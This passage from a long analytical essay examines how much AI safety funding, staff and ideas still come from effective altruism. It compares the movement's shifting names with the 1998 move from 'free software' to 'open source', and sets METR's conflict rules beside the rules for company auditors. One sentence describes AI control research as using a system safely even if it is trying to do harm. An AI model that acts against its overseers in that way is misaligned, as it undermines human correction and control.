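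Bak-Coleman's best point uses METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full, then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. METR applies this test to the staff working on a particular assessment, and promises to replace anyone who fails it or disclose the conflict in its report. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of funders, alumni and friends, where replacing one person changes very little.

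METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy, and the policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with labs as well as the labs' secrets. METR couldn't get access to unreleased models without promising confidentiality, but outsiders can't check whether it has disclosed every conflict of interest that matters.

### The auditors' rules

The rules for auditors of U.S. public companies are a useful comparison, because these auditors also inspect confidential records and tell the public whether to believe a company's claims about itself.

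| Question | Company auditors | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, through a committee of its outside directors | Donors and some governments; companies give access and tokens |
| Who may own shares? | Auditors on the job and their immediate families may not own the client's | Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares; METR's donors may |
| How long may they stay? | The lead partner must hand over after five years | The six began in October 2026 |
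| May they review their own work? | An audit firm may not design a client's accounting system and then audit it | METR advises companies on safety policies and reviews their risk assessments |
| Who checks them? | A federal oversight board inspects audit firms | No public regulator; the draft Great American AI Act would license auditors |

METR is stricter than the auditors about fees but looser about reviewing its own work. It helped invent policies in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted them. If METR finds that a company kept to such a policy and is therefore reasonably safe, it is also judging its own idea. This conflict does not depend on funding from EA donors.

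Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. METR earns no such fees, so it has less to lose by criticizing a policy it helped to design, though it could still be reluctant to admit that the idea was bad. It could leave advice on safety policies to others, but that would be harder for METR than for an accounting firm, because few other groups have the expertise for either evaluation or policy advice.

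## From free software to open source

Most of the people and organizations that dropped the effective altruist label did so after 2022, too recently for anyone to know how well their ideas will last without it. Some supporters of free software made a similar change in 1998, when they began to call it "open source" so that big companies would use it. They said at the time that this was marketing, and their opponents replied within two weeks. Both sides published their reasons, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

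### What Stallman meant by "free"

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change, then usually convert it into a form that only a computer can use. A company that sells only the converted form keeps control of the program. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began campaigning against this in 1983. The next year he started work on GNU, an operating system that its users would control.

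In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman calls a program free if its users may run, study, and change it, and pass on copies with or without their changes. The term doesn't refer to price. If a hospital's free appointment system has a fault, the hospital can hire anyone to fix it, whereas with proprietary software it has to wait for the seller. Stallman's objection to proprietary software is moral, so he would still object if the seller fixed the fault immediately.

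He designed the GNU General Public License (GPL) to protect these freedoms. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program has to give its users the same rights, a condition known as copyleft. Other free licences are "permissive", meaning a company may build the code into a proprietary product.

### Why some supporters wanted another name

In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the web browser market to Microsoft, announced that it would publish its browser's source code. Eric Raymond, whose essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system had helped persuade the company, flew to California to advise it. He thought free software had a short time to win over business.

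Christine Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and wasn't a programmer. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, says that newcomers who heard "free software" thought of the price, and that supporters then had to explain that they meant free as in freedom, not as in beer. She came up with "open source" and thought it was good enough. Because she had little standing among programmers, she left it to Todd Anderson, who was one. At a strategy meeting that week he simply used the phrase while talking about something else, and a few minutes later another person used it without seeming to notice. The group agreed on it before the end, though only about a tenth of her notes from the meeting concern the name. (A company called Caldera had advertised an "open source code model" in 1996, as a reader of her article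 pointed out.)

Peterson insists that the problem with "free software" was confusion over price and that nobody raised its politics. But Raymond (1998), in *Helping Netscape Make History*, complained that the term was ambiguous and also that it made "corporate types nervous". In *The Origins of 'Open Source'* he added that most of the damage came from the term's association with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He knew that this association was unfair to the Free Software Foundation, Stallman's organization, but thought the foundation's real position "didn't matter" because executives were reacting to its reputation.

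Both accounts may be accurate, since Peterson could have invented the name to prevent confusion while Raymond promoted it to escape the politics. The person who thinks of a name and the people who spread it can have different motives, though people who ask why a movement changed its name often look for only one.

Raymond also wanted the movement to explain the change publicly, and he did so in *Linux Journal*, which its members read. He promised that the change would not compromise their ideals.

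### How Raymond and Perens promoted it

In 1997 Bruce Perens drafted guidelines on which licences were acceptable to Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux. In February 1998 he removed the references to Debian, and the text became the Open Source Definition. Perens recalls that when he sent Stallman the guidelines, Stallman called them a good definition of free software. "Free software" and "open source" therefore covered almost the same programs from the start.

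Perens and Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative that month, with Raymond as president. The founding board decided to concentrate on explaining and protecting the label, according to the Open Source Initiative (2006), and by October 1999 it had published a list of approved licences. The founders also tried to register "open source" as a certification mark so they could threaten to sue companies that misused it, but the US trademark office refused because the phrase was too descriptive.

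Raymond promoted the term to the press and the technical publisher Tim O'Reilly to businesses. In April O'Reilly invited 18 leaders of the movement to a "Freeware Summit", where they voted for the new term. One of his staff then asked the hotel to change the sign, according to the Foresight Institute's *1998*.

### The arguments against the new name

Stallman considered adopting "open source" and then decided against it. In *It's Still Free Software*, dated 16 February, Stallman (1998) answered both of Raymond's complaints. He admitted that "free software" was ambiguous, but one of its two natural meanings is the right one. He thought "open source" was worse because its only natural meaning is that you can look at the code, which is also true of many programs that nobody outside the company may change or share.

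Stallman was mostly right about this. His later essay cites an official definition from the state of Kansas that makes this mistake. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) explains that researchers now use a separate term, "source available", for code that people can see but not freely use. Google marketed its Android phone software as the first truly open platform, but *Free your 'most open' Android* (2018) found that Google's openness was "strictly conditional".

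Stallman replied that making executives nervous was no reason to stop talking about ethics. He expected the practical arguments to bring in many users, but thought somebody would sooner or later offer them a proprietary program with some advantage. He thought only people who had learned to value freedom would refuse it. In his later essay, he imagines a company whose proprietary program works extremely well. A pure open source enthusiast would be surprised and ask for a copy, while a free software activist would turn it down and help write a replacement. Until such a case arises, the two can work on the same code without noticing that they disagree.

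Richard Stallman wrote that some developers had already been keeping quiet about freedom and ethics for years to please business, and that the new name, "open source," was a way of doing more of it.

Supporters of the new name could answer that companies had to use the software before anyone could teach them why it mattered. Perens believed this, and a year later he thought the teaching should begin. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, Perens (1999) wrote that the world was now paying attention, thanks to Raymond, but that the campaign had played down users' freedoms and overshadowed Stallman's foundation. He feared that the Open Source Initiative was drifting from the values on which he and Raymond had founded it, and said he would promote the definition independently.

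Perens is a better witness than Stallman on this point because he had wanted the plan to work. He objected to how the campaign had gone but didn't reject the label. He still thought "free software" and "open source" meant the same thing. He later asked people to write "Open Source" with capitals, as the proper name of a campaign to promote free software to business.

### Business adoption

Stallman concedes that the practical approach worked "in its own terms" and persuaded many businesses to use free software and even to write it. Raymond's *History of the Open Source effort* lists corporate announcements from 1998. In June, IBM said it would sell and support Apache, a free program that runs websites. In July, Oracle promised to adapt its database to Linux, and by September Intel had bought a stake in Red Hat, a company that distributed Linux. References to "open source" in American newspapers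 and magazines rose steadily from zero in January.

The rise in press references is weak evidence, since any new term starts at zero. To learn whether the movement was getting more attention, Raymond would have had to count articles that used either name. The company announcements are better evidence, but some of the movement's biggest successes came before the new name:

- Netscape decided to publish its code before the February meeting, and its decision prompted the meeting.
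- Red Hat had built a business on free software since 1993.
- Apache was the most widely used web server by April 1996, with 29 percent of the sites surveyed, and Apache Group's *APACHE WEBSERVER SERVES OVER HALF THE INTERNET* (1998) put its share at 50.24 percent in January 1998.

Apache had therefore gained about 21 percentage points of market share in the 21 months before anyone proposed the name "open source". By January 2001 it had 58.75 percent, according to ServerWatch's *The January 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey is out* (2001), a gain of less than nine points in three years. The slower growth doesn't mean the name did harm, because a program with half the market has less room to grow. But IBM was adopting software that already led the market, and might have done so whatever people called it.

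The later gains are even harder to credit to the name. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) includes an estimate that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion to write themselves the open software they now use. Savings that large explain much of the corporate enthusiasm without marketing. The same paper dates IBM's embrace of open development to 2002, four years later than Raymond does. The most plausible claim for the name is Peterson's, that it helped the software spread quickly into business in the first months, though there is no way to test this.

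### Licences and talk of freedom

The share of projects adopting copyleft licences has fallen over time, according to *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026). Of the more than 131 million projects in the study, 83 percent had no licence. Of those with a licence, about 70 percent had used a permissive one and about 15 percent a copyleft one.

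Programmers have reasons to avoid copyleft licences besides the name "open source", which played down users' freedom. The Open Source Initiative approves copyleft licences too, but many programmers pick whatever licence is already popular or customary for their programming language. Some companies have also moved towards copyleft for business reasons, so a copyleft licence doesn't prove that the software's owner cares about users' freedom. The makers of Elasticsearch, a search program, replaced a permissive licence with a commercial one in 2021, as cloud companies were selling other firms' open software as a service, and adopted a copyleft licence in 2024.

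Nobody seems to have counted how often people in the field talked about freedom before and after 1998. Stallman and Perens, who were well placed to notice, both said such talk became less common, but both wanted more of it. Surveys of contributors are a partial substitute. For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues asked 242 contributors in 2020 the same questions that researchers had asked between 2000 and 2002. About 80 percent said they contributed partly because they believed source code should be open, and this reason ranked about as high as it had twenty years earlier.

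That counts against the idea that the movement's values disappeared, but the evidence is limited. The earlier surveys were taken after the change of name, so they can't show its effect. Respondents were volunteers, many of whom came through a link on Twitter. Raymond would also have agreed that source code should be open, so the question doesn't distinguish his view from Stallman's. Another survey found that 53 percent of developers reported a strong ideological motive, but *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024) notes that these developers had different ideologies in mind.

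Stallman worried mostly about users, and the evidence about them supports his concern. According to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), earlier research found no strong evidence that ideology drove organizations to adopt open source. That has begun to change, as European workplaces now choose software partly to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. But their concern is which country controls the technology, and that fits awkwardly with software that anyone in the world may use.

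### Planned Parenthood and intelligent design

The change from "free software" to "open source" looked cosmetic at first, but it became a real change as people joined who had heard only the practical arguments. Two other renamings help show what evidence can distinguish a cosmetic change from a real one.

In 1942 the Birth Control Federation of America became the Planned Parenthood Federation of America. Advocates of the new name wanted to reassure people who thought "birth control" meant not having children at all. Margaret Sanger, who had founded the federation's main predecessor, disliked it. The change was largely cosmetic at first, since the clinics went on providing contraception. During the 1940s some of them also offered infertility treatment and marriage advice, which the new name described better than the old one. A historian who compared the clinics' work before and after 1942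 but stopped at 1943 would have missed this.

In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't require public schools to teach creation science, because the requirement promoted religion. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, told teachers to read students a statement that mentioned intelligent design, the idea that some features of living things need an intelligent cause. The statement also referred students to the textbook *Of Pandas and People*. Parents sued, and their lawyers obtained the book's drafts. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the judge found that the drafts had defined creation in the same words that the later text used for intelligent design. Soon after the 1987 ruling, the writers had replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words.

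The drafts are unusually good evidence because they are dated, the same people wrote them before and after the word changed, and they were not meant for the public. Comparing them shows that the idea stayed the same. It doesn't show whether the idea is true, and the same comparison would work equally well on a cause one admires.

By that test, the Open Source Definition was just as cosmetic, since Perens had copied it from Debian's guidelines. But he and Raymond were open about what they were doing, whereas supporters of intelligent design presented it as different from creationism. A cosmetic change becomes deceptive only when people claim it is more than cosmetic.

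The equivalent evidence for an AI safety group would be the internal documents it used to choose projects before and after it dropped the EA name, but few of these are public. The closest example is the Center for AI Safety's move from "existential risks" to "societal-scale risk". However, the first phrase comes from a funder's grant record and the second from the Center's press release, so they aren't two drafts of the same text.

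### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Raymond's main reason for a new name applies well to effective altruism. People who avoid the EA label often think, as he did about free software, that the movement's real views no longer matter because audiences learn of its reputation first. His opponents' warning also applies, and it resembles Matt Reardon's fear about safety groups that moderate their message. The 1998 change suggests that a movement can start to lose its message quickly, since Perens was complaining after a year. It also suggests that the original beliefs can survive for decades among the people who do the work.

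The comparison is weaker in other respects. "Open source" was a new name for nearly the same thing as free software, while AI safety is only one of the causes that effective altruists support, and some of the field's founders came to it independently of them. A programmer could also tell whether a program was open source by checking its licence against a definition, but AI safety work has no such definition. Of the four kinds of tie, the name was the first that Raymond's allies changed, and they did so together and published their reasons. Most people in AI safety have dropped the EA name one at a time and without explaining why, though Coefficient Giving published its reasons for taking a new name.

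Companies didn't have to trust Raymond, or care about his politics or Stallman's, because they could install Linux and see whether it crashed. An official can't test a forecast about AI that way, and a new name doesn't make the forecast easier to check.

Raymond was also offering companies software they wanted because it cost less and often worked better. AI safety advocates mostly ask companies to accept delays, inspections and limits on what they may build. Probably no name would have persuaded the heads of the leading labs to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

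## How much of the field's money, staff and ideas still comes from effective altruism

Open source changed most as it attracted people who had heard only the practical arguments for it. To tell whether AI safety is changing in the same way, we need to know who funds the field, who works in it and whose ideas they use. There is far more evidence about the funding than about the people.

### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

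The best recent estimates are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects, so it knows the other funders well. It warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it counts some money twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
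| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
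| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Various |

These add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total and should supply 54 percent of the 2026 total, so its share is falling even though its giving has more than doubled. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund counted every grant from two of Coefficient's funds, which probably includes some work on other subjects. With the lower figure, Coefficient's share for 2025 would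 still be 69 percent.

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied about 6 percent in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025), 86 percent of that year's round went to AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz are the two biggest names in AI safety funding, and people in the field often treat Tallinn as the alternative to Moskovitz. But in 2026 Moskovitz became SFF's second donor and supplied $29 million of its $63 million main round.

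An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that nearly all the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Since then Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised €50 million over three to seven years, though his foundation had already been making safety grants since 2023.

The OpenAI Foundation is the large exception. It is new to the field, and its money comes from a company whose executives once wanted to shed their ties to EA. But Manifund's $250 million figure is an estimate, and the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. If the foundation gave nothing in 2026, Coefficient's share of the total would be 62 percent.

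### Adding companies and governments

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams or what governments spend on theirs. To work out how much difference that makes, we first have to decide which donors count as EA. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) pointed out that being "an EA funder" isn't a yes-or-no matter, since all sorts of foundations support charities that effective altruists like. So it is safer to calculate the share twice:

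- The narrow count includes Coefficient, Longview, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of CEA, together with its successor.
- The wide count includes every funder in the table except Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation. It is an upper limit, because it treats Tallinn and Beckers as effective altruists.

The companies publish no safety budgets, but Olson (2026) reported a count of their safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It also criticizes the count for not defining safety work. That criticism is fair, because the count could include both an engineer who stops a chatbot from swearing and a researcher who studies deception.

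If each of the 373 costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and computing power, the total is $373 million a year. Government spending is even harder to estimate. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. Suppose governments together spend $150 million a year.

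| What the total includes | Total | EA share, narrow count | EA share, wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors only, 2025 | $566 million | 83% | 98% |
| Donors and companies, 2025 | $939 million | 50% | 59% |
| Donors, companies and governments, 2025 | $1.09 billion | 43% | 51% |
| The same three, 2026, with companies and governments unchanged | $2.38 billion | 51% | 67% |

Effective altruism therefore supplies nearly all the charitable money and perhaps half of all the money. The estimate of half depends heavily on the guess about company spending. If each safety employee cost $3 million, because experiments on large models use so much computing power, EA's narrow share for 2025 would drop to 26 percent. The estimate for charitable money is much firmer and matters more to nonprofits, which can't apply for the money that companies such as Google DeepMind spend on their own staff.

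Some of the smaller figures are also uncertain. According to *Announcing Trace*, Manifund's grants database, Trace, includes rough estimates where funders don't report, because Manifund considers guesses more helpful than nothing. Manifund also says an AI system assigned most of the cause labels. It can itemize only 9 percent of the money it believes the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given. But these funders are small enough that even large errors would barely change the shares.

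### If Anthropic's money arrives

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away stock worth $112 billion at the listing price, and its employees have pledged more. If founders and staff together gave $1 billion a year to AI safety, less than 1 percent of the founders' promise, the 2026 total, including companies and governments, would rise to $3.38 billion. The narrow share would rise from 51 to 65 percent if all the new money counted as EA money, and fall to 36 percent if none of it did.

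The same donation can thus support either conclusion, depending on how one classifies the donor. Torres, a former researcher on existential risk who now regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and expects the listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. But employees choose their own charities, and an engineer's gift to her old school, for example, doesn't fund effective altruism. The known signers of the 10 percent pledge are about 1 percent of the staff.

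EA's share of the funding is better measured by who chooses the grants than by who earned the money. If an Anthropic employee who has never read an EA book gives $5 million to one of Coefficient's funds, Coefficient's staff decide how to spend it. If an employee who is an effective altruist gives $5 million directly to a university laboratory, EA institutions have no say. Suppose half of the $1 billion went through Coefficient and Longview. EA's narrow share would be 50 percent, almost exactly what it was before.

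Coefficient says it is already planning for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", though it doesn't name Anthropic and admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they get now is worth more than money that arrives in two years, and it is therefore helping them grow in advance. If the new money comes, much of it may go to groups that Coefficient picked and built up, even when the donors give directly.

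New donors would also make nonprofits less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but more dependent on a single AI company, since the donors' fortunes would all depend on its value. Some groups, however, such as METR, refuse donations from employees of frontier labs, and the Astralis Foundation refuses them from major AI companies and their staff. The new donors could still help these groups indirectly by paying for university courses or fellowships that Coefficient now supports, which would free Coefficient's money for the evaluators.

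In October 2026, Coefficient announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, so that they won't profit from the AI policies they support. The choice of recipient still reflects Coefficient's ties to effective altruism, because few funders outside the movement would think of giving the proceeds of an AI investment to a bednet charity.

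### Lightcone and the donor it lost

If any group could separate itself from EA entirely, it should be Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs *LessWrong*. It fell out with both the movement and its biggest donor. By 2024, Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy not to recommend grants to organizations that build the rationalist community, even for their other projects. According to a participant in a *LessWrong* discussion that year, Moskovitz didn't believe in that work and felt that funding it damaged his reputation. By that account, he was distancing himself from the rationalists for much the same reason that others were leaving EA.

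Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, wrote in the same discussion that he had spent about 40 percent of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, which he found painful and thought had achieved little. He had since concluded that most of what the movement does about AI is harmful. Within what he considered reasonable bounds, he had tried to get the EA community to shut down, including by urging various people to reconsider their relationship with it.

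Habryka's opponent in the discussion thought an outsider would still see a single movement. He compared Habryka to an Episcopalian who insists that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, even though they share friends, motives and often policies. He proposed judging such claims by how fiercely the groups fight each other and how often they want the same laws. He thought the factions usually end up on the same side by the second test, supporting AI legislation and warning politicians about the danger. Someone else replied that conservative Anglicans and Baptists belong to the same wider world but are separate in important ways, since they have different members and pay for their own churches.

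Two years later, the funders came back together. In July 2026, Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, where donors pool money and independent evaluators recommend how to spend it. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round. The Long-Term Future Fund, which CEA had started, closed in August and sent most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, even though Habryka had wanted the EA community to disappear.

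The fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, as well as Caleb Parikh, an adviser to the Long-Term Future Fund's successor. Habryka's opponent was therefore right that the groups overlap in money and people. But the evaluators make their own recommendations, and most of them don't work for Coefficient. Lightcone can still disagree about which projects deserve support, even though some of the donors are the same.

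### How people enter the field

A 2025 EA Forum post estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. If that is roughly right, at least 700 of them, or nearly two-thirds, joined the field around or after the FTX collapse. Some were already effective altruists who changed jobs, but many must have entered when few people were publicly identifying with EA, and had never used the label themselves.

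The author built the estimate by listing organizations and guessing how many people at each worked on safety. At least one reader thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly low. The estimate shows how fast the field has grown but doesn't cover what the newcomers believe.

Surveys of AI safety researchers about effective altruism (EA) face two biases that work in opposite directions. If 30 percent of the field are effective altruists, and they are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer because the survey circulates on sites they read, they will make up about 56 percent of respondents. But some respondents will share the movement's ideas and deny the label, as many people did after FTX collapsed. A surveyor would learn more by asking what people have done, such as attending an EA conference or taking a grant, and by drawing names at random from people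 who have written safety papers.

The programmes that bring people into the field provide better evidence than any opinion survey so far. BlueDot Impact, whose courses Matt Reardon complained about, began giving grants on a large scale in 2026. By 1 November it had made 95 grants to people switching careers, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller ones averaging $3,000. A year earlier it had given 17 grants worth less than $10,000 in total.

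BlueDot is taking over the job of funding individuals, which openly EA institutions used to do. The Long-Term Future Fund gave between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, many of them to individuals, then 20 in 2025. Its successor is called the Transformative AI Fund, so even EA's own grant programme has dropped longtermism from its name. Coefficient used to fund career changes itself, but handed that programme to BlueDot in September 2026.

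Funding for university groups has changed in a similar way. In 2022 Open Philanthropy paid for the Harvard AI safety team's office through CEA. Coefficient now supports student safety groups through Kairos, which was founded in 2024 and has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. A student can join one of these groups and later get a paid job without meeting anyone who uses the term "effective altruism".

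Coefficient is still the funder. It has given BlueDot $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised, plus a grant to run the transferred programme. Judged by its funding, the whole entry route has only been rebranded. But the rebranding may still change the field, because the newcomers will eventually run the field. Some of them will have learned to worry about AI as a security or engineering problem, and will see no reason to compare it with causes such as malaria.

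### Whose ideas

The field's basic vocabulary came from outside the effective altruism movement, though from groups close to it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace it to MIRI and Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and before them to transhumanism. Both institutes predate the term "effective altruism". MIRI set out in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and began working on the risks only in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

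The terms these two groups promoted include "alignment" and "corrigibility", which means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Researchers and officials still use "alignment" constantly, and a fund for corrigibility research that Lightcone set up in 2026 attracted more than 100 applicants in its first round. Campos and Schiff also report criticisms that most members of the early institutes had no background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems, and that AI safety had become a "near-monoculture". Concepts can remain in use despite these problems if people who don't share their inventors' outlook find them useful.

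Redwood Research used money from Coefficient, an EA funder, to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to do harm. The US government now funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through AI Forge, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation. If "control" there means what Redwood means by it, an idea developed with EA money has become a subject of ordinary government research in a few years.

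One tracker's counts of published AI safety papers are evidence of the field's independence from effective altruism. In 2019 it found nine papers, five of which (56 percent) had a dedicated safety organization or funder behind them. In 2026 it found 954, of which 150 (16 percent) did. The number of papers with such backing rose thirtyfold, but most of the growth came from researchers elsewhere.

These figures exaggerate the change somewhat. The starting year has only nine papers, and a language model classified papers as safety research from their titles and abstracts. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as chatbots that state falsehoods, is blurry. A thousand small academic papers may also matter less than ten widely read ones. Still, if the tracker is even roughly correct, most people who write about AI safety are paid by someone other than the movement's donors.

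Academic research isn't fully independent of EA either. Schmidt Sciences is the largest funder in the 2025 table with no particular connection to EA, and it gave more than $10 million to 27 research projects in its first round. But the five-member advisory board of its safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and someone who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. They can influence which questions get money, though they don't decide what the researchers find and may well be the best people for the job.

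EA reasoning remains easiest to see in the subjects funders choose. Macroscopic supports research on the welfare of AI systems, and Longview has run a private fund for it. Hardly anyone concerned only with AI's danger to living people would start with that subject. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's concerns include AI's effects on young people and biological and cyber attacks, which also worry many people outside EA. The British government's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, and its backers include an EA-linked fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. They need to agree only that alignment research is useful.

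Policy ideas have spread in the same way. The teachers' union wrote its rules for AI before it met anyone from the field, and officials worried about China wanted limits on chip exports for their own reasons. But funders still influence how people argue for a policy. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's grant rounds said it didn't want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In October, the fund withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher after learning of public statements it called disturbing. Most donors would probably do the same, but confrontational campaigners have few other places to apply for funding.

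### What would survive without the movement's donors

Someone who believes AI safety has outgrown effective altruism can argue that the field would continue if every EA donor stopped giving. Google DeepMind would keep its safety researchers, the British institute would still test models, and most of the academics would still publish, because their universities and governments pay them. The argument that AI might kill people now alive would be no stronger or weaker. On this view, effective altruism was an early patron of AI safety and is no more responsible for the field today than the Rockefeller Foundation is for molecular biology.

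A sceptic would reply that the thought experiment leaves out the organizations that would close or shrink. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. Epoch AI, whose figures on AI progress journalists and officials cite without considering who funded them, is getting $68 million over three. The student groups, career grants and advocacy organizations mostly rely on the same few donors. Bak-Coleman thinks most members of the evaluators' alliance do too, and names only the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception.

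Very few people control this money. Coefficient has 43 staff on teams that focus on AI, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. This lets Coefficient act fast. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new safety institute 12 days after first talking to him. It also means a mistaken belief shared by a few dozen people can shape a large part of the nonprofit field before anyone outside can object. This can happen even if the researchers aren't effective altruists, and the funder's new name doesn't change it.

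Some organizations have survived losing an EA funder. The Center for AI Safety got its last Open Philanthropy grant in 2023 and was still launching new campaigns in 2026. Lightcone survived its ban with help from other donors, mainly Tallinn. The Center for AI Policy, which never persuaded the big funders that lobbying was worth their money, shut down. It is safer to have several funders at once, as FAR.AI does. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its 2025 commitments came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others. If Coefficient left, FAR.AI would have to cut its plans but could still pay some of its staff.

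Research inside companies and universities no longer needs effective altruism, but the nonprofits that train newcomers, lobby governments and check the companies' claims still depend heavily on its donors. These are the groups whose independence the public has most reason to care about. If those donors left, companies could easily replace the money, since $1 billion a year is small compared with what they spend on computing. But a group that investigates Anthropic would then depend on Anthropic or its rivals. For evaluators and lobbyists, the realistic alternatives are government grants, which arrive slowly and change with elections, and a much larger number of donors who have never heard of them.
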